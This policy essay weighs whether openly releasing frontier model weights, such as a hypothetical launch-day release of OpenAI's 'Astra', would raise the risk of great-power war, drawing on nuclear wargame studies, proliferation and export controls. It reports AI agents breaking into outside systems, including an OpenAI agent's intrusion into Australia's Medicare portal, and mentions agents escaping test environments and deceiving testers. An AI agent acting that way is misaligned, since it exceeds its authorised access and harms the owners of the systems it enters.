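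Twelve weeks would be far too long in a military crisis. India struck Pakistan 15 days after the 2025 attack near Pahalgam. Australia had no reason to suspect a hostile state in June because it did not know about the intrusion. If it had discovered the intrusion on its own during a confrontation with China, it might well have suspected Beijing.

OpenAI had begun its review partly because some of its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*. OpenAI's August report, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, says that OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. A developer can evidently trace its agents within days once it knows what to look for. Jose and Thomas report that Anthropic, Google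 and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their agents got into outside systems.

In the Australian case, OpenAI was running its own closed model, so it had the agent's instructions, a record of its steps, and other runs it could search for similar intrusions. If someone else had run a downloaded model on private machines, the developer would have had none of this, and could not have reported the breach, stopped the agent, or confirmed that nobody had ordered the attack.

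Losing the instructions may matter most, because they help distinguish an accident from an attack. OpenAI claimed that its agent was only looking for health statistics, and Australia could check this against records that an American court could compel the company to produce. If a Chinese military laboratory made the same claim about an agent it ran on downloaded weights, few people in Washington would believe it, even if it was true.

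Some evidence would survive, including the victim's own network logs and any software the agent left behind. Intelligence services could still intercept messages or recruit informants. The largest open models need at least one expensive server, so investigators could also look for whoever owned or rented one, though smaller models leave fewer such traces.

Attacks made with closed models can also be hard to trace, because the developer's records may lead only to a false name. The Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of distillation had allegedly used fraudulent accounts. Anyone can already download a model that writes working cyberattacks, and so avoid leaving records with a developer. Publishing another model of the same strength would therefore make attribution only slightly harder. The effect would be much larger if the new model could carry out attacks that no existing open model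 could.

### Whether shared defensive AI makes up for it

Advocates of release can answer that the same model would help victims notice and trace intrusions. Australia's experience partly supports this argument. A model that checked the portal's logs every night might have caught the agent in June, and one that sorted the agency's email would have found OpenAI's warning within minutes. Many governments would hesitate to send such logs to a foreign company, but with an open model they could analyse them on their own machines.

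Shared models could also make accusations easier to check. If Australia accused China of an attack, Indonesia or Brazil could examine the published evidence with the same models and say whether it agreed. A great power tempted to retaliate might find it harder to ignore several independent findings that it had the wrong culprit.

An openly released model would help most with detecting intrusions. It can detect an intruder's unusual behaviour, but even better analysis can't identify the attacker if the logs contain no evidence of who it was. Attackers could also use their own copy to practise leaving false clues until the model attributed the attack to somebody else.

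Faked recordings raise a similar problem. Kempkey and colleagues mention a standard for attaching a record of origin to pictures and video, which helps people recognise genuine material. Someone running an open model can leave the record off, so the standard would work best if governments agreed in advance to distrust anything without one. Shared defensive AI could plausibly prevent many intrusions and the crises they would cause, but it does less to replace the developer's records when an intrusion has succeeded and leaders want to know whom to blame.

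### Language models in simulated crises

Military staffs may turn to AI for advice in a crisis, partly because time is short. To study what advice they would get, Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries in a 2024 wargame. Most of the models escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. The models tested are now several generations old.

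In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

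At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the game's random accidents escalated a lesser nuclear attack or threat. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved some concession, even when it was losing.

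GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with a deadline. This suggests that a model that gives cautious advice in ordinary tests may not do so in a fast-moving crisis. However, the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

The game's rules help explain these alarming results. The side that escalated further on a given turn gained territory, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. A player that held back would usually lose, whereas a real government can often hold back and keep most of what it has. Payne also gave one of the leaders a reckless personality. Finally, 21 games are too few to establish how often a model would behave in a given way.

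Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, ran a much larger test and found more restraint. They gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and varied which country the model advised. The models answered each version five times, producing about 380,000 answers in all. In the escalation scenarios, they recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

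The two studies' results differ less than they seem to. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players together made about 31 decisions per game. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used at least once in almost half of such games. Differences in rules and scenarios probably explain much of the remaining gap, since Jensen and colleagues asked single multiple-choice questions with no opponent and no score.

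Neither study tested how human staffs act after reading a model's advice, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive. Staffs might learn to discount aggressive advice, but they would have less time to question it in the crises where it was most dangerous.

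### Copies of one model on both sides

The United States and China would be very unlikely to let the same company advise both their armed forces, but their military staffs could both download the same open model, perhaps without knowing that the other had done so.

If both sides used copies of the same model, they might misunderstand each other less. In one of Payne's games, Claude repeatedly went further than it had announced. It did so on purpose, but GPT-5.2 assumed that Claude was misjudging itself. A model that expects its opponent to reason as it does would make fewer such mistakes against a copy of itself. Each side's staff could also ask its own copy how the other side was likely to interpret a planned move.

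Shared mistakes are the main danger. Suppose a model misreads a harmless explosion at sea as an attack 5% of the time. If two rivals use different models whose errors are independent, there is a 9.75% chance that at least one side misreads the event, but only a 0.25% chance that both do. If they use copies of the same model that always make the same error, there is a 5% chance that both misread it and no chance that only one does. Copies would therefore cause fewer false alarms, but each one would alarm both sides, leaving neither calm enough to explain what had happened.

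Real copies would be less consistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, the answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and about 10% of the time when advising the United States.

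The language a model reasons in may also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne's games were all in English, and found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. An American and a Chinese staff could give the same facts to identical copies of a model, each in its own language, and receive quite different advice. A staff that relied on its copy to predict its rival might therefore be badly wrong.

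A rival could also use its copy to run thousands of simulated crises and find the threats that most often led the model to recommend backing down, or the false reports that most often fooled it. Each side can protect itself by training its copy further on secret data, but then neither can use its own copy to predict the other side.

Payne's games between copies of the same model do not show which effect is stronger. Two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and their game ended after seven. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert. But the two pairs played different scenarios, and each model played itself only once. The results are no reason to expect rivals with the same model to be calmer.

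### Help with building nuclear weapons undetected

AI might also help more countries build nuclear weapons. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe a race between technologies that help states build these weapons secretly and technologies that help others detect them. They worry that language models could replace some of the experts a weapons programme needs, including those who design the weapon or arrange the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Combined with 3D printing, a model might also help a state make parts it could not import without attracting attention.

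Detection of secret nuclear weapons programmes is thought to be well ahead today. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either usually requires large plants that leave traces. Inspectors have concentrated on this stage because a state can assemble the weapon itself in a small laboratory. But detection tends to improve in jumps after a failure comes to light, as when Iraq's secret programme was discovered in 1991, while commercial AI improves steadily.

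Allison and Herzog represent the balance between detection and concealment with illustrative scores of 50 for detection and 20 for concealment. At hypothetical rates of 10 points a year for concealment and 5 for detection, the scores would be equal after six years. If detection also made a single jump of 20 points before then, this would take ten years. They offer their model as a way of thinking about the race rather than as a forecast.

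The political scientist Alexander Montgomery doubts that AI will help nuclear weapons programmes much, because states have often struggled to absorb complicated new technology. Allison and Herzog answer that commercial AI is different, since most countries already have people who know how to use it. Their answer is convincing for software, but a country would still need uranium, which the Soviet Union struggled to find even after it had the American design.

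Open release would add to the danger by making a state's use of AI harder to detect. The developer of a closed model might notice a customer asking about centrifuges month after month and report it, but would have no record of what a state asks a downloaded model running on its own machines. The state can also remove any training that makes the model refuse. Inspectors could use the same model to search satellite pictures and shipping records, but Allison and Herzog point out that inspection agencies are often slow to adopt new tools.

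Waltz argued that more nuclear states would make the world safer and Sagan disagreed, but even Waltz wanted them to appear slowly. The most dangerous period may come before a new state has the bomb. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 without starting a war between great powers. Similar strikes on a country that Russia or China had firmly promised to defend could start one, and fear of a hidden programme might lead a government to strike on weak evidence. A model that helped engineers run a secret enrichment plant would therefore be much more dangerous to publish than one that could only explain how a bomb works.

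## How full release compares with delay, selective sharing and secrecy

The four tests give very different results for a good open model and for the best model in the world. The first case is a model about four months behind the best closed ones, of the kind companies now publish regularly. In the second, hypothetical case, OpenAI publishes the weights of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model, on launch day.

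### A model four months behind the frontier

Suppose an American company wants to publish a model four months behind the best closed models. In early December 2026, anyone could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was about three months behind. In general ability, the American model would give neither China nor Russia anything new.

Releasing an older model would not do much for deterrence. A government that fears American domination is afraid of models it cannot get, so an older one would not reassure it. If the older model could help someone find missile launchers, break into networks or mislead investigators, Kimi could probably do much the same. A board could reasonably conclude that the release would hardly affect the risk of great-power war, and decide whether to go ahead based on other considerations, such as the effect on profit or crime.

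But a model can have a dangerous skill that its overall score doesn't reflect. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's offensive cyber abilities before releasing it, and that Tencent did the same with Hy4. An American model with a lower overall score might therefore be the best hacking tool available for anyone to download. The assessor should compare the two models skill by skill, after removing their safeguards and training them further for the task, because a hostile user would take both steps.

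The assessor also needs to know what hardware the model requires. If a model as good as Kimi ran on one chip instead of a whole server, more armed groups could use it and investigators would have more trouble tracing its users.

Even careful tests leave some things unknown. Users keep finding better ways to use a model for months after its release, when the publisher can no longer withdraw it. Outsiders cannot see what Chinese companies hold in private, and no benchmark measures how much stronger a model would make an army. These unknowns matter little if a better open model already exists, but more if the company would be releasing the best one in the world. That depends partly on what Beijing allows Chinese companies to release.

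### American and Chinese policy in December 2026

The United States does not generally restrict the publication of model weights. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, called for a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to models with advanced cyber abilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It does not authorise any compulsory licence for publishing a model.

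Officials finished the detailed framework in August but did not make it public. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework explicitly leaves open models unrestricted once their developers release them. MacCarthy objects to this exemption in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). He has a point, since a developer can still correct a closed model after launch, but reviewing an open model is of little use unless it happens before release.

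American officials worry more about Chinese open models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August, 60% of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different AI models, went to open models, most of them Chinese. The article discusses a congressional report that recommends the United States build up its own open models. The administration has considered making companies disclose their use of Chinese AI but has stopped short of restricting the models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

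China may soon restrict its own open-weight models. In a speech in July, Xi Jinping called for both open source and "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two. On 16 October the Chinese government proposed new export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. According to Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, the draft covers models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, models with two trillion or more parameters, and models ranked among the world's ten best. If meeting any one of these conditions were enough, Kimi K3 would need a licence. Foreigners could still use such models through websites and apps.

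The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. In the meantime, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, which ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says no earlier revision of the list required. Registration has not stopped open releases. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October, according to a state-linked account quoted in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). But Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights, as Ding and Anderson note.

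If Beijing did stop its companies from publishing their best models, the American company's model, four months behind the frontier, might be the best that anyone could download. China would still gain almost nothing from its release, because the Chinese government could use Chinese models at home, but Russia, smaller states and armed groups could gain a good deal. A board should therefore check Chinese policy before each release.

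### Publishing Astra's weights on launch day

OpenAI began to roll out Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after calling it its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In the hypothetical case, OpenAI posts the weights for anyone to download on the morning of 3 September.

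China would probably gain several months in cyber capability, and Russia at least as much. Both could use the time to plant lasting hidden access in foreign networks.

The release would do little to reduce the motive for preventive war, because rivals could not count on getting OpenAI's next model. The advantage from Astra itself would also probably be too brief to make a deliberate war worthwhile.

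The effect on nuclear forces depends on whether Astra could break into the networks that carry warnings and launch orders. If it could, each side would have reason to fear a disarming strike by the other. Even if it could not, governments might need weeks to be sure of that, and a crisis during those weeks would be unusually dangerous.

Full release would probably do the most harm in crises that involve other countries and groups. People who could never have built such a tool could remove its safeguards and run it on a rented server. A victim would have more suspects and no records from OpenAI to consult.

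Before such a release, an assessor would need to find out:

- how many serious flaws Astra can find that the best published model misses
- how quickly the owners of the affected systems can repair them
- whether Astra makes any progress against realistic copies of nuclear command networks
- whether a rival has already stolen the weights or built something as good.

A company could make a fair estimate of the first and ask its customers about the second. It would need a government's help with the others. The June order gives the National Security Agency a classified process for testing cyber capabilities, so an American company could ask the agency. But American testers know their own networks much better than Russian or Chinese ones, and a vulnerable Russian network endangers the United States too. Nobody has data on how leaders would behave in the first weeks after everyone got such a tool.

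On present evidence, releasing Astra openly on launch day would make great-power war more likely, though nobody can say by how much. Release would look much safer if an equally capable open model already existed, or if the owners of critical systems had repaired most of the flaws Astra could find. Proof that China had stolen the weights would change this conclusion less than it might seem, because Russia and everyone else would still gain from the release.

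### Five choices

OpenAI and the American government would have other choices besides immediate release and secrecy.

| Choice | What a rival gains | Motive for preventive war | Nuclear forces | Crises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | The whole model at once | Slightly weaker until the next model appears | Command networks may be exposed before anyone can repair them | Many new attackers and suspects |
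| Release after hardening | The whole model some months later, with fewer flaws to exploit | Much the same as now during the delay | Safer, if armed forces make repairs in time | Many new attackers, but fewer easy targets |
| Access for allies | Only what it can steal or copy | Perhaps stronger, if the rival feels surrounded | Allied networks become safer | Few new attackers, and the developer keeps records |
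| Sharing with the rival | The model, or only safety knowledge | Weaker if it gets the model, otherwise little changed | More dangerous with the model, slightly safer with safety knowledge | Few new attackers and better communication |
| Secrecy | Only what it can steal or develop | Strongest, if the rival suspects a decisive lead | Flaws remain unless the developer reports them | Few new attackers, unless the model leaks |

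On most of these tests, release after a period of hardening is clearly better than immediate release. It is harder to say whether it is better than giving only allies access, which avoids arming new attackers but leaves much of the world unable to use the model to defend itself.

### How much delay helps

Hardening means using a model to find and repair flaws before attackers can use the same model. Suppose Astra could find 1,000 serious flaws in important systems, and 100 of them are in equipment that nobody can update. If owners repair half of the remaining fixable flaws each month, 550 flaws are left in total after one month, about 210 after three and about 130 after five. The first months of delay therefore remove the most flaws. By the fifth month, somebody else might be about to publish a comparable model, so waiting much longer would achieve little.

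Ding and Anderson report one precedent, in which Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3's security and warned organisations about flaws before publishing the weights in August. But the published model could still turn Firefox's new security fixes into working attacks before users had installed them. Hardening therefore has to continue until users have installed the fixes, and defenders need a way to handle flaws found later.

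In the essay he published through Meta, Mark Zuckerberg proposed a way to harden systems without delaying a release. Developers would give the government intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and lend it engineers to help repair the flaws found with them. In the example, suppose the government received a checkpoint three months before Astra was finished and could use it to find 600 of the 1,000 flaws. If owners repaired those at the same rate, about 530 of the 1,000 flaws would remain on launch day, compared with 210 if the finished model were held back for three months. Doing both would leave about 150.

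A checkpoint is an unfinished model, so it cannot reveal abilities that appear late in training. More copies in more places also make theft easier. Zuckerberg would give early access to the American government, but not to hospitals in Brazil or the Russian early-warning system. He suggests the government might also get "some period of advantage" in using advanced systems. To Beijing, that would look like a head start for American intelligence, the opposite of what deterrence through open release is supposed to achieve.

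Zuckerberg objects to delay mainly because he thinks even a month could be enough for the United States to lose its lead. He makes an exception when American laboratories are more than a few months ahead, since taking more time may then be safer. The objection makes little sense for a developer about to publish its best weights, because publication gives away its lead in models the same day. It is a better argument against delaying the sale of closed models.

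### A tiered approach

*Beyond the Binary* proposes that developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Most models would remain freely available. For a model that crosses a danger threshold but has clear scientific uses, the developer would let only vetted researchers download the weights. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already control access to sensitive data this way. Other researchers could use the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can run experiments without obtaining the weights.

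The developer would support its decision with a safety case, a document that sets out exact claims about the risks and the evidence for each. For Astra, one claim might be that, when examining a power grid's control system, it finds no serious flaws that the best published model misses. A board can test a claim like this far more easily than a general assurance that the model is safe.

The weakest part of the proposal is letting researchers download the weights. A leak of medical data harms the people in the database, but a single leak of Astra's weights could have the same effect as publishing them. If 200 institutions each had a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 87%. The sandbox is therefore much better than downloads for a model at the Critical level.

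A developer could also try to remove the dangerous abilities and publish the rest, as Moonshot and Tencent did to some extent. *Beyond the Binary* describes several such techniques, including "unlearning", which tries to erase particular knowledge from a trained model. But it considers them immature, and it is unclear whether they can stop a determined user from training the knowledge back in. The paper accepts that some models may become too dangerous for any open tier.

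Tiered access also depends on what other developers release. *Beyond the Binary* points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would have withheld as too dangerous. If an American company keeps Astra in a sandbox, defenders gain time only until a developer with lower standards catches up.

### Access for allies and rivals

Allies could use Astra on OpenAI's computers to repair their networks. OpenAI would keep records of their use and could cut off anyone who misused it. This access would help countries whose safety matters greatly to the United States, such as Britain, which relies on only a few submarines and the systems that send them orders.

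Allies may doubt that they can count on this access. In June the American government briefly banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5, a step the Brennan Center (2026) called "chaotic". According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nobody outside the new framework knows whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. An ally that cannot depend on access to American models has good reason to download a Chinese model or build its own.

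Sharing Astra with China or Russia would give that rival most of what it would gain from a release, without arming everyone else. Sharing might make the rival less afraid, but if it used Astra on American computers, it would have to reveal its interests to an American company. Congress would be unlikely to accept such sharing.

Safety knowledge is much easier to share. The United States lost almost nothing when it explained the idea of warhead locks to the Soviet Union, whereas Gorbachev never believed Reagan's offer to share a missile shield. AI developers could tell rivals how they stop agents from escaping a test environment, or how they detect that a model has learned to deceive its testers. Some of this knowledge has other uses. For example, a good test of hacking ability also helps a developer train a model to hack better. The American and Chinese governments could begin with containment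 methods and accident reports, because these don't help anyone attack.

### The safe monopoly that nobody can guarantee

OpenAI cannot offer the alternative with which opponents often compare open release, a world in which one careful company keeps its best model safe for good. China might steal Astra's weights, learn from its answers or build an equivalent. OpenAI's agents have broken into other organisations' systems. Rivals of the United States might also threaten to sabotage the project, either because the American government uses the model in ways that frighten them or because they fear that it will.

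Suppose immediate release would add 10 units of risk compared with a perfectly kept secret, and theft by one rival would add 4. If theft has a 50% chance, secrecy adds 2 units on average, so release is worse by 8 units rather than 10. Opponents of release would still be right in this example, but they would have overstated the difference. With a less dangerous model or a more careless company, accounting for theft could make release the safer choice.

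Advocates of release make the opposite mistake. Zuckerberg calls laboratories keeping powerful models for themselves "the most dangerous scenario", and compares this with a world where everyone has the models and defenders use them well. A fair comparison would also include hospitals that never install the software fixes, and the options between full release and secrecy. A developer can keep its weights private and still sell access, warn the owners of vulnerable systems and let outsiders test the model.

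Secrecy also keeps the choice open, whereas release can't be undone. A company that withholds Astra in September can still publish it in February if the repairs go well. This is a reason to wait when the evidence is poor and likely to improve soon, but not to wait indefinitely, because rivals go on developing their own models.

### What release does to agreements on AI

Once a company has published a model, no agreement between governments can withhold it from anyone, though governments can still limit chips and later models. On 16 November the United States tightened its rules on Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. Suppliers now need a licence if a data centre would give Chinese users more than roughly the computing power of 330 advanced chips, according to VOA's *США обмежили віддалений доступ Росії та Китаю до передових чипів для суперінтелекту*.

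A limit of this size would stop someone from training a frontier model but not from using a published one. At the speed assumed earlier for GPT-5, 330 chips would take about 16 years to train it. The same chips could immediately run about 40 copies of a downloaded model that needs eight chips. Chip controls therefore remain quite effective at keeping a rival from training its next model, but they do little to stop a small group of hackers from using one that is already published.

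Full release would also make limits on AI harder to verify. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally record the weights they are training. Inspectors would check a sample of these chips against the training runs their owner had declared. If a state used 1% of its declared chips for a banned run, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. This check would miss chips the state had never declared, so inspectors would also have to trace chip sales and look for hidden data centres. They would have little hope of finding everyone who ran a published model on a single server.

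Limits on how armed forces use AI are even harder to verify. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. An inspector can count missiles, but cannot tell from outside whether an officer reads a computer's advice before approving it. An army could also change the software after the inspector left.

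No written statement from the talks mentions the Shenzhen understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machines unless governments define which decisions people must make. China's official account was vaguer than Bessent's. The Chinese news agency Xinhua said Xi wanted the two countries to work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

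The two governments had agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November Bessent said the dialogue had begun. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They were also setting up a direct channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents. By early December neither government appeared to have reported on a formal first round. Bessent's stated aims did not include publishing model weights, and Russia was not part of the talks.

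A warning channel would be useful if an American company's agent broke into a Chinese network, provided the company noticed and told Washington. It would be much less useful if the agent was running on downloaded weights, because Washington might know no more about it than Beijing did.

Publishing Astra would also have left the American government with less to offer. Bohr and Stimson wanted to bargain with atomic secrets, which they couldn't have done after giving them away. Washington could similarly offer China supervised access to a model in return for inspections of Chinese data centres. Beijing might refuse, but if it could download the model, it would have no reason to accept inspections in return for access.

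Published models could help the two governments negotiate a ban on AI systems above a certain cyber capability. Both could test the same published model and set the limit relative to its results, without revealing their best secret systems. An older open model would serve this purpose as well as Astra, and would give attackers nothing new.
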